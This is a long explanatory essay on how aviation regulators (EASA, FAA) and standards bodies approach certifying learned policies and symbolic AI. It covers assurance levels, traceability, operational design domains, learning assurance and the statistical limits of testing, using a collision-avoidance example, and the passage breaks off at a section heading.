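# Certifying reinforcement learning and symbolic AI in aviation

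## How aircraft systems are certified and what learned and symbolic components are

In aircraft certification, a government agency confirms that an aircraft and all its systems meet safety rules before the aircraft enters service. The agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Their methods developed around software in which people wrote each instruction, and they are poorly suited to two branches of artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system improves by trial and error, adjusting its actions to collect more of a numerical reward. In symbolic AI, a program derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

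Regulators began with neural networks that learn from labelled examples to recognise things in sensor data. Most of the industry's proposals still rely on learning of some kind. But EASA noted in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that some applicants were turning back towards knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards.

### From a function to an assurance level

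The agencies rarely dictate how to build a system. As Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), professional bodies write standards, and the agencies recognise some of them as acceptable ways for a company to show compliance. The four most important are ARP4754 for the development of the whole system, ARP4761 for the safety assessment, DO-178C for the software and DO-254 for the hardware.

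The work starts with a list of what the aircraft and its systems have to do. For each function, engineers ask how it could fail and how bad the result would be. The severity of the worst result then fixes two things: a ceiling on how often the failure may happen, and a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development has to be. For large aircraft the scale looks like this:

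| Worst effect of the failure | DAL | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | E | No target |

Durand and colleagues describe a hypothetical but realistic aircraft that lands itself. They class a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic and allow it once in a billion approaches, while they class a neural network's failure to detect the runway as only major and allow it once in ten thousand. Their network does not operate the controls, and conventional software bounds and monitors its output. A component that itself chooses the manoeuvre has less of this protection, so its failures can easily fall into a more severe category.

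A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours, so nobody demonstrates the top target by flying. For hardware, engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of the parts. Software has no such rate, because it does not wear out and its failures come from design mistakes. Engineers therefore conventionally assign it no failure probability and rely on the rigour its DAL requires. Durand and colleagues want developers to follow the process for the assigned DAL but also to estimate how often the network fails across its operating conditions. They say EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient.

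### How DO-178C builds confidence in software

DO-178C in effect requires a chain of documents, each of which someone can check against the one before. Engineers break the system's requirements down into software requirements, then a detailed design, then code, and reviewers examine each step. Every requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines and the test results. Every line of code must also be traceable to a requirement, so that reviewers can catch code that nobody asked for.

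Tests are also based on the requirements, so a program can pass every test and still contain a branch that no test entered. Structural coverage addresses this by measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also drive every decision to each of its outcomes. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, three tests are enough for the line "if the intruder is closing and is less than 35 seconds away, sound the alert": one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If a programmer had mistyped the second condition so that it had no effect, the third test would expose the mistake.

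All this assumes that someone can write down what the software should do, since a tester cannot otherwise tell a pass from a failure. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, defines correctness formally in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ the required result. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. Goodloe calls requirements this precise "actionable specifications" and treats them as the foundation of the whole method.

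### Three components for one task

Suppose an aircraft must avoid colliding with another, the intruder, and can do so only by changing height. At each moment it can continue as it is, climb or descend. It needs one component to find the intruder and another to pick the manoeuvre, and there are two quite different ways to build the second.

The first component is a perception network trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect camera images and label each with the intruder's true position. A training algorithm then compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the difference. The trained network takes an image and returns a position.

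For the manoeuvre, one option is a learned policy, a function that maps the observed situation to an action and that comes out of RL. Here there are no labels, since nobody has written down the right manoeuvre for every encounter. What the engineers supply is an environment, usually a simulator, and a reward. The standard mathematical description of the problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

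- *S*, the set of states. A state *s* holds what matters about the present moment: here, the intruder's height relative to the aircraft, the vertical speed of each of the two, and the time left until they come too close.
- *A*, the set of actions. An action *a* is continue, climb or descend.
- *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s′* follows when the aircraft takes action *a* in state *s*.
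- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking that action in that state.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π assigns an action to each state: *a* = π(*s*). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], where *t* counts the time steps. "Markov" refers to the fairly strong assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that bears on the future. If the intruder's pilot has just accepted an instruction to climb and the state omits this, the model of the encounter is wrong before training begins.

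A numerical example shows how a reward shapes behaviour. Suppose a policy makes a single decision, with a penalty of 10,000 points for a collision and 5 for a manoeuvre. If the collision risk is 0.002 for continuing and 0.0005 for climbing, the expected penalty is 20 points for continuing and 10 for climbing, so the best policy climbs. If the risks are 0.0006 and 0.0002, the expected penalties are 6 and 7 points, so the best policy continues, even though the collision risk is three times as high as for climbing. This choice follows from the ratio between the two penalties, which an engineer may have picked because training went smoothly with them. No one wrote a requirement that permits it.

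The RL policies discussed here finish training on the ground, and engineers freeze their parameters before approval. An RL system can also keep learning during operation, which is how Goodloe describes RL, but EASA does not currently accept such systems.

The other way to choose the manoeuvre is symbolic. A *fact* is a statement that the system holds to be true, such as "the intruder is below". A *rule* has the form "if these facts hold, then add this one". Facts and rules together make up the *knowledge base*, and the *inference engine* is the program that applies the rules to the facts. Take three rules:

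1. If the intruder is closing and less than 35 seconds away, it is a threat.
2. If a threat is below, climbing is the preferred manoeuvre.
3. If the aircraft is at its maximum altitude, climbing is unavailable.

An intruder approaches from below, 25 seconds away. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds the fact "the intruder is a threat". That fact triggers rule 2, and the engine adds "climbing is preferred". It continues until no rule yields anything new. If the aircraft is also at its maximum altitude, the engine derives that climbing is both preferred and unavailable, then stops because no rule covers that case. The fault arises because nobody anticipated how the three rules, each sensible on its own, would combine.

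This is roughly how symbolic AI differs from an ordinary rule-based program, in which people code every rule and the order in which the rules run. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's most recent draft guidance, the agency separates the two because a symbolic system draws its own inferences from the knowledge base and so needs additional oversight, whereas an engineer can fully trace a hand-written program. EASA calls the symbolic family "logic- and knowledge-based AI". A hybrid system combines approaches, for example with a network that proposes a manoeuvre and a rule-based checker that accepts or rejects it.

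### Where traceability and coverage stop working

If a policy network meets the requirement "do not descend towards an intruder below", it does so through all its weights together, with no single weight corresponding to the requirement. Durand and colleagues point to the number of parameters, often millions, and to the fact that the weights come from training data, whereas physics and requirements fix the constants in a conventional control program. Tracing a weight back to a requirement therefore means going through the data. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise described learned behaviour as hard to capture by passing requirements down from system to component.

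Structural coverage fails for a different reason, which is that it is too easy to achieve on a neural network. The program that runs the network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products and, in the most common design, replaces any negative sum with zero. That replacement is the only decision in the code that depends on the input, and one input normally produces negative sums in some neurons and not in others, which exercises both branches. A single test case can therefore give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Researchers have tried to repair the measure by counting activated neurons instead of lines of code. Goodloe finds this no more informative, because activating every neuron is not difficult and means little.

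More of the conventional certification method applies to a symbolic system than to a neural network, because engineers can trace each rule to a requirement and review it in plain language. But code coverage is almost as uninformative for a symbolic system as for a network. The inference engine is a general-purpose loop, so a handful of facts will exercise all of its code while most combinations of rules remain untested. In both kinds of system, behaviour depends far more on the weights or rules the program reads than on the program's code.

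By Goodloe's criterion, the learned policy has one advantage over the perception network. People can write a specification for collision avoidance because they have built such systems by conventional means, and Goodloe names the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu as a case where testers have properties to check. The perception network's only specification is its labelled examples, because nobody can specify what an aircraft looks like in every possible image.

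### The operational design domain

If nobody can trace a component's behaviour to requirements line by line, it helps to specify exactly where that behaviour must be correct. The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions, with ranges and limits, in which an AI component is meant to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain, a coarser description for the whole system. Car makers use "ODD" for the system level, which causes some confusion between the aviation and automotive literatures.

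Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, worked out an ODD for a component that gives vertical collision-avoidance advice. The networks in their system compress a table of advice that engineers computed beforehand, so they are not products of RL, but the conditions suit the running example well:

| Variable | Declared range |
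|---|---|
| Type of intruder | Aeroplane |
| Intruder's height relative to own aircraft | −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min |
| Vertical acceleration of each aircraft | −⅓ to ⅓ g |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 s |
| Vertical speed that own aircraft can reach | At least 2,000 ft/min |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 s |
| GPS error | None |

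Some of these limits follow from others. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically, each at 5,000 feet per minute, close 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds the table allows, so a larger height difference does not matter. The last two rows are idealisations. A reaction time of zero may be reasonable for an autopilot but not for a person, and a safety case based on this ODD supports no claim about a pilot who takes five seconds to react. The perception network would need further rows for brightness, contrast and blur.

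Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, name the ways data can relate to such a domain. In an edge case, one variable is at its limit. Corner cases lie where the limits meet, for instance with both aircraft at their maximum vertical speeds, the least time left and the greatest height difference. The four quantities in the policy's state give sixteen corners. Outliers fall outside the ODD. Novelty, probably the most troublesome category, covers data that lie inside every declared range but would have been outside the ODD if the engineers had thought of one more variable. One example would be an intruder following its own collision-avoidance system. It fits every row of the table, but it may climb when the aircraft climbs.

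Their example is a component for take-off with a declared speed limit of Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that the airlines will discover.

How much detail is enough remains a matter of judgement. Werner and colleagues list sixteen attributes for the horizontal counterpart of the component above, whereas a European research project had listed six for the same use. The shorter list did not specify the type of intruder, so it included helicopters. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that a plain table like theirs cannot show that the range of one variable depends on the value of another. The table therefore covers every combination of values within the listed ranges, including some that no aircraft can fly.

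### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Learning assurance is EASA's replacement for the part of the conventional method that does not work for learned components. It consists of the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and is sufficiently general and robust. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for the data and training, forming a W.

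The process still begins with requirements, but these now include the ODD and data quality requirements, which cover how accurate the data must be, where they come from, how people label them, and how well they represent the conditions of use.

In the next step, data management, developers collect data across the ODD, label and clean them, and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and they do not use the test set until the end. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. Developers also have to show that the data are complete. One method that EASA describes is to divide the ODD into cells and count the data points in each. Dividing each of the four quantities in the policy's state into twenty intervals gives 160,000 cells, and including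 the acceleration of both aircraft raises the total to 64 million. The method is barely usable for images, because no one can list all the backgrounds against which an intruder might appear.

Before training, the developers fix the design of the network, the training algorithm and the measures of success. They also have to provide a generalisation bound, a guarantee about how much worse the model may do in operation than it did in development. Write *G* for the gap between the two error rates. The guarantee takes the form P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ: the gap stays below a tolerance ε except with a small probability δ. A classical result from statistical learning theory gives

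*G* < √[ (*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* ]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how complex a function the network can represent. If *d* is one million, a gap below one percentage point takes more than 120 billion labelled examples. EASA concedes that for large networks such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. For the time being it points to bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, for which the developer needs a large test set. Either kind assumes that the data come from the same distribution as the situations in service, and a controller whose actions determine what it meets next puts that assumption under strain.

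Developers train the model, check its results on the validation set, change the settings and train again until performance is good enough. They use the test set only after that. They also check that the model is stable, meaning that a little sensor noise does not change its output much, and that it is robust at edge cases, at corner cases and outside the ODD. If the results are poor and the developers correct the data or the settings, the test set may no longer count as unseen, and they may have to assemble a new one.

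In the second V, developers prepare the trained model to run on an aircraft. They freeze the weights, convert the model to a format that the avionics computer can execute and often shrink it by removing connections or rounding numbers. Any of these steps can alter the model's behaviour, so developers repeat the verification on the converted model with the test set. They then use ordinary system methods for integration. EASA wrote the steps mainly for supervised learning and left RL out of the 2024 guidance. The draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment this June covers both RL and symbolic AI.

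## What regulators and standards bodies accept today

EASA's final guidance covers supervised learning in detail and unsupervised learning in outline, while RL and symbolic AI appear only in a draft. The FAA settles new questions project by project instead of starting with general guidance. These limits exist mostly because nobody has yet agreed on what an applicant would have to show. They do not rest on a finding that learned policies or reasoning systems are unsafe.

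### What EASA's 2024 guidance admits

EASA's concept paper is not law, and the agency describes the 2024 issue as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It also warns that following the paper does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the paper's objectives to a live project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant record how they will handle something the existing rules do not cover. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has already handled the first applications from several manufacturers and suppliers this way.

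Whether a component qualifies depends on how it learned and how critical it is. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept nothing above design assurance level (DAL) C. For unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns such as clusters in unlabeled data, it will accept only DAL D. EASA's paper defines reinforcement learning (RL) but sets no objectives for it, and EASA postponed both RL and symbolic AI to later issues of the paper.

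EASA set the ceilings because operators have little experience with components built under the guidance, and because there is still no accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Generalisation bounds are a particular weakness for unsupervised learning. EASA gives no separate reason for postponing RL, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency chose to start with the techniques that industry uses most and understands best.

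Engineers can normally lower the DAL of one part if an independent part guards against its failure. For a catastrophic failure, for instance, ARP4754 allows two independent parts at level B instead of one at level A, under certain conditions. EASA does not allow such reductions inside an AI constituent, its term for the package that holds the model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A developer therefore cannot put a network and a checker in one package and use the checker to justify developing the network less rigorously. EASA's wording is less clear about a checker outside the package, where a run-time monitor would usually sit.

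EASA also classifies systems by how much authority people give them. The 2024 paper contains objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the collision-avoidance task.

| Level | Division of authority | Collision-avoidance example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Compiles traffic statistics |
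| 1A | The system sharpens a person's perception | Highlights the intruder on a display |
| 1B | The system helps a person choose, and the person acts | Advises "climb", and the pilot flies the climb |
| 2A | The system can choose and act in support of the person's goal, and the person can override it | Flies the climb while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | The same, but person and system share a goal and an understanding of the situation | Works out a route around traffic together with the pilot |
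| 3A | The system has full authority, and a person safeguards it from a distance | Climbs on its own, and alerts a supervisor on the ground if something is wrong |
| 3B | The system has full authority, and no person takes part | Climbs on its own, with no supervisor |

The person remains accountable for the operation at Level 2, but this is no longer obvious at Level 3. EASA postponed Level 3 partly because it would first have to determine who is accountable for the system's decisions.

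### The proposed rule and the 2026 draft

EASA is preparing binding rules, but they cover a narrower range of systems than its newest draft guidance. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft of the regulatory text for public comment. The NPA responds to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 108 of the Act amends the basic law on aviation safety, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft through aviation's own rules.

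The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. It has this scope because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, committed the agency to building on the 2024 concept paper. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. As Ryan describes it, that proposal would add areas of use but not training methods, so a binding European rule for RL does not seem to have a date.

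EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. It covers RL, symbolic AI and Level 3. The consultation ended on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the paper as "proposed". It is the last concept paper EASA plans under its current roadmap.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* summarises the introduction to the draft, but it is a secondary account, so the details need some caution. According to the summary, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. For symbolic AI, the draft adds "LKB assurance", a counterpart to learning assurance named after EASA's abbreviation for logic- and knowledge-based AI. In both cases, developers have to show that whatever shapes the system's behaviour is correct, complete and representative. This means the training data for a perception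 network, the knowledge base for a symbolic system, and presumably the practice scenarios for a learned policy.

Correctness and completeness need separate checks. Each of the three collision-avoidance rules is correct, but together they do not cover the case of an aircraft at maximum altitude with a threat below it.

The training environment poses a problem for certifying RL. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that existing guidance requires developers to identify this environment, meaning the hardware and software libraries, and to qualify it if they want credit for it. The preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. This works reasonably well with photographs of runways, because developers can test the model on pictures that have nothing to do with the training software. But a learned policy has often been trained only in a simulator, and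 most of its tests take place in a simulator too, so its developers will find it much harder to argue for certification without relying on the training environment.

Two other ideas in the draft could help a learned policy get certified. The first is credit for a "net safety benefit": if an applicant demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. This would be a change, because certification has traditionally counted the harm a system does when it fails but not the accidents it prevents. The second is delegated oversight, in which an independent system takes over a person's supervising role at Level 3. This resembles run-time assurance, which is covered by ASTM's existing standard F3269.

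### The industry standard and its dates

Industry is writing a standard to accompany the rules. EUROCAE, which produces European standards for aviation equipment, and its American partner, SAE, are drafting it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. It covers supervised models that do not change in service, up to DAL C, the same limit as in EASA's guidance.

In early December, EUROCAE's page for working group WG-114 still gave 31 December 2026 as the target date and listed a meeting for 7 December. The group also plans a separate report on RL, with a target date of 30 June 2027, which has not changed either. The report will be a gap analysis comparing what RL requires with what the standard provides. Someone will then have to write the missing parts, so an industry standard for learned policies is unlikely before 2028.

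Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and a frozen network on a properly built computer always gives the same answer to the same input. EUROCAE's statement of scope describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for the models in ED-324. The difficulty is that engineers cannot tell from a network's weights what answer it will give.

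This is how the European documents treat each technique:

| Technique | Concept paper, 2024 | NPA 2025-07 | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Proposed Issue 03, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Up to DAL C | Levels 1 and 2 | Up to DAL C | Included |
| Unsupervised learning | DAL D only | Levels 1 and 2 | Outside scope | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Postponed | Outside scope | Gap analysis due June 2027 | Included |
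| Symbolic AI | Postponed | Outside scope | Outside scope | Included |

### The FAA's route through individual projects

The FAA met with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It asks applicants to use existing processes wherever these still work. Where they do not, the agency and the applicant write an issue paper, the American equivalent of a Certification Review Item. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this approach "applications-first" and EASA's "standards-first".

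The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once training ends, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. The FAA will begin with static models. An RL policy with frozen weights counts as "learned", so this distinction does not prevent an applicant from proposing one. EASA also excludes systems that adapt in service, but its 2024 guidance limits the training method as well, and excludes policies trained by RL even if their weights are frozen.

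An American applicant would still have a hard time. One of the roadmap's principles is to avoid treating AI as if it were a person. Designers and developers remain accountable, and they will have to show that the system's decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements. The roadmap also recommends starting with functions of low criticality, such as advice at DAL D, and gaining experience on drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft.

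Collins Aerospace took this advice with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function is at DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

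Cofer, who co-wrote this account with two others, works for Collins, the applicant. Still, the account shows that the FAA can fit a neural network into its existing process, at least as far as agreeing on how to show compliance. The case is a rather weak precedent for RL. Collins had an algorithm that gives the right answer for any input, so its engineers could check the network against it wherever they liked. A bad suggestion also mostly wastes fuel, and the pilot has time to reject it. A learned policy for collision avoidance lacks both the reference algorithm and this tolerance for bad suggestions.

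### When a network copies a computed policy

Some controllers fall between the cruise-level network and a policy trained by RL. For example, the networks that Werner and colleagues studied reproduce a table of collision-avoidance advice. Such a table can come from the same kind of Markov decision process that RL uses. If engineers know the transition probabilities *P* and the reward *R*, they can calculate the best action for each state directly, without trial and error.

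Under EASA's definition, the network that copies the table is a product of supervised learning, with states as the inputs and the table's scores as the labels. The 2024 guidance can therefore apply to such a network if its DAL is C or lower, even though it behaves like a controller.

Learning assurance then supports the claim that the network is faithful to the table. In the earlier example, the expected penalty was 20 points for continuing and 10 for climbing. If the network returns 14 and 16, each score is off by 6 and the advice changes from climbing to continuing, which raises the expected penalty by 10 points. In general, if no score is off by more than ε, the action that the network prefers is at most 2ε worse than the table's best action in that state. This guarantee requires a limit on the largest error anywhere in the ODD, which an average over a test set does not provide.

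A network that copies the table perfectly also copies its errors, such as those caused by setting the penalty for a collision too low. Engineers therefore have to validate the table separately, which they can do because *P*, *R* and the calculation are all open to review.

The definition would also admit a network trained to copy an RL policy. A developer could train a policy by RL, record its actions in millions of states and use them as labels to train a second network, which would then count as supervised. EASA's data objectives would probably rule this out, because developers must verify that their labels are correct and nobody has an independent source of correct actions to check the RL policy against.

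### Where symbolic AI begins

It is similarly unclear which symbolic systems count as AI, and for these systems the classification decides whether an applicant can use DO-178C alone. EASA's definition of AI has changed several times. Its first roadmap included any technology that appears to emulate human performance. The 2024 concept paper adopted the wording of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, under which AI generates outputs that influence its environment in pursuit of objectives set by people, which, taken literally, also describes an ordinary autopilot.

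Under the final AI Act's narrower definition, which EASA now follows, an AI system must *infer* from its inputs how to generate its outputs. Waller's presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists knowledge bases, inference engines, expert systems, symbolic reasoning, and search and optimisation methods as symbolic approaches. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that automatically execute operations based on rules defined solely by people.

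The exclusion is harder to apply than it looks, because people also write all the rules in a typical expert system. The difference must depend on whether the programmer works out the consequences of those rules in advance or the inference engine derives them when the system runs.

An engineer can move a small system across this line without changing anything the aircraft does. The three collision-avoidance rules depend on four yes-or-no facts: whether the intruder is closing, whether it is less than 35 seconds away, whether it is below, and whether the aircraft is at its maximum altitude. An engineer could list all 16 combinations, assign an action to each and code the result as a lookup table. This would also reveal the missing rule, because the row with four yeses would have no valid action. The table is an ordinary program, and DO-178C applies to it at any DAL. With thirty such facts,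 the table would have more than a billion rows, too many for anyone to review individually. At that size, the extra oversight has a practical justification, regardless of the legal wording.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but they do not remove the difficulty. They count expert systems as AI, but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. So search alone does not make a program AI, even though "search and optimisation methods" are on Waller's list. The guidelines also exclude some machine-learning models that only speed up a long-established calculation, as in weather forecasting. The cruise-level network arguably belongs in that group, but excluding it would help aviation engineers little, because they still could not trace its weights to requirements.

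EASA uses "hybrid AI" to mean a mixture of AI techniques, such as a neural network with a symbolic reasoner, and includes large language models under the term. A learned policy with a hand-written checker is a hybrid system in the broader sense, but EASA treats it as an AI constituent (the policy) and a conventional item (the checker). The developer can certify the checker under DO-178C today.

### One collision-avoidance policy under these criteria

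A policy trained by reinforcement learning can fall outside the 2024 guidance solely because of its training method, even when its criticality and autonomy are within scope. Suppose a Level 1B policy advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the safety assessment assigns it DAL C because air traffic control and the pilot's own lookout provide other protection. The guidance covers Level 1B and DAL C, but not reinforcement learning. An applicant could seek approval now for a network that gives the same advice but was trained to copy a computed table.

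That network would still have to meet substantial requirements under the 2024 objectives. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produced its result, with suitable detail and timing. When an intruder is 25 seconds away, the pilot probably needs little more than the advice itself and the intruder's position on a display. Engineers and accident investigators need much more, including recorded data that lets them reconstruct why the system advised "climb". Where the model remains too opaque to meet the objectives in full, EASA expects the applicant to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

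The same policy could instead run on a cargo drone with no pilot on board, flying the manoeuvre itself while a supervisor on the ground steps in only after an alert. This would be Level 3A. With fewer safeguards around the policy, the safety assessment might also classify its failure as hazardous, which means DAL B. The policy would then be outside the 2024 guidance on all three counts, and so far only Proposed Issue 03 addresses its level of autonomy. If EASA adopts the net-safety-benefit rule and keeps its present ceiling, an applicant could try to lower the requirement from DAL B to DAL C by showing that the policy reduces the drone's collisions.

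According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, one source of such evidence in the draft is "shadow operations", in which the system runs during real flights to collect data. If the policy does not control the aircraft during those flights, it can recommend a climb while the aircraft stays level. The recording then contains the recommendation and the level flight, but not what would have happened if the aircraft had climbed.

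## Why test results for perception do not carry over to a learned policy

A recording of level flight contains little evidence about a policy that would have climbed, but it is good evidence about a network that detects other aircraft. The camera would have captured the same images whatever the network reported, so engineers can run those images through any version of the network and count its mistakes. Most of the statistics behind learning assurance depend on this kind of replay.

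### What a clean test supports

If a perception network fails with unknown probability *p* in a situation picked at random from service, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials of this kind is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When engineers see no failures in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident in ruling out any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that *p* is below 1%. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

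The last column below uses the fleet from the first section, a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, and counts every flight hour as one trial.

| Failure probability to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Guarantees of this type assume that the examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution and that the model will later receive data from that same distribution. Gerchinovitz states both assumptions in *Fondements théoriques du deep learning* for the simplest case, a classifier with two possible answers.

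Independent test cases are harder to get than they seem. The runway detector of Durand and colleagues was tested on 3,488 real images, but these came from only nine flights. If every image counted as a separate trial, a test with no failures would put the failure rate below 0.09%. But images from one approach share a runway, weather and light, and counting each flight as one trial gives a limit of 28%. The real limit is somewhere between the two, and neither is close to the target of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. Durand and colleagues used simulated cases to estimate the failure rate, and a run they cut short for the example gave 0.0058, which is 58 times the target. As one remedy, they suggest shrinking the ODD by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

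A separate test set still requires far fewer examples than a guarantee from the training data. For a gap in error rates of one percentage point, the classical bound in the first section requires more than 120 billion training examples, and the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, says deep networks might need perhaps trillions. With test data that played no part in training, about 15,000 independent examples are enough for the same gap at 95% confidence, however large the network is.

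The guarantee depends on using the test set sparingly. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), warns that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control this reuse. If developers try a hundred finished models on the same set and keep one with no failures, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 7.6/*n*. If they also use each result to design the next model, even that limit no longer holds.

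Measures based on the size of a network's weights can also be a poor shortcut for judging how well it generalises. EASA commissioned a two-year research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect and two partners. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) lists misreading generalisation bounds as a pitfall, because some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. An applicant who relied on one of them could choose the worse network.

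### Why tests cannot reach the highest targets

The difficulty of demonstrating a failure rate as low as one in a billion predates machine learning. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, made this argument about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive more or less at random, so any failures also occur more or less at random. If each input causes a failure with probability *p* and the program receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second. For it to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, *p* must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵.

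On average, a tester would wait ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see such a program fail once. Running ten copies at once would cut this to 114,000 years, and ten thousand copies would cut it to 114 years, though Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

They then reject two possible solutions. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six bugs, the trend line reaches the target after 23 bugs, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years. The second is redundancy. Three separately written versions that run once a second, vote on the output and each fail on one input in a million would together fail about once in 100 million hours if their failures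 were independent. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent. I expect the same of redundant policies trained with the same simulator and reward, since they have a more obvious common cause of error than separate teams of programmers do.

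Butler and Finelli conclude that one must either relax the reliability requirement or give up on measuring it by experiment, and they like neither option. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". For conventional software, aviation gave up on measuring reliability by experiment and relies on the development process instead, but that option is less available for a learned policy.

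Butler and Finelli accepted that a system can reach the top targets if engineers can test it much faster than it runs in service, but thought this unrealistic for real-time control. That part of their argument is now dated, because a small policy network in a simple simulator may well run a thousand times faster than real time. On a thousand processors, three billion simulated hours would then take 125 days. An applicant can therefore reach the count in the table, as long as a simulated hour is as good evidence as an hour in the air.

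### A policy chooses its own test data

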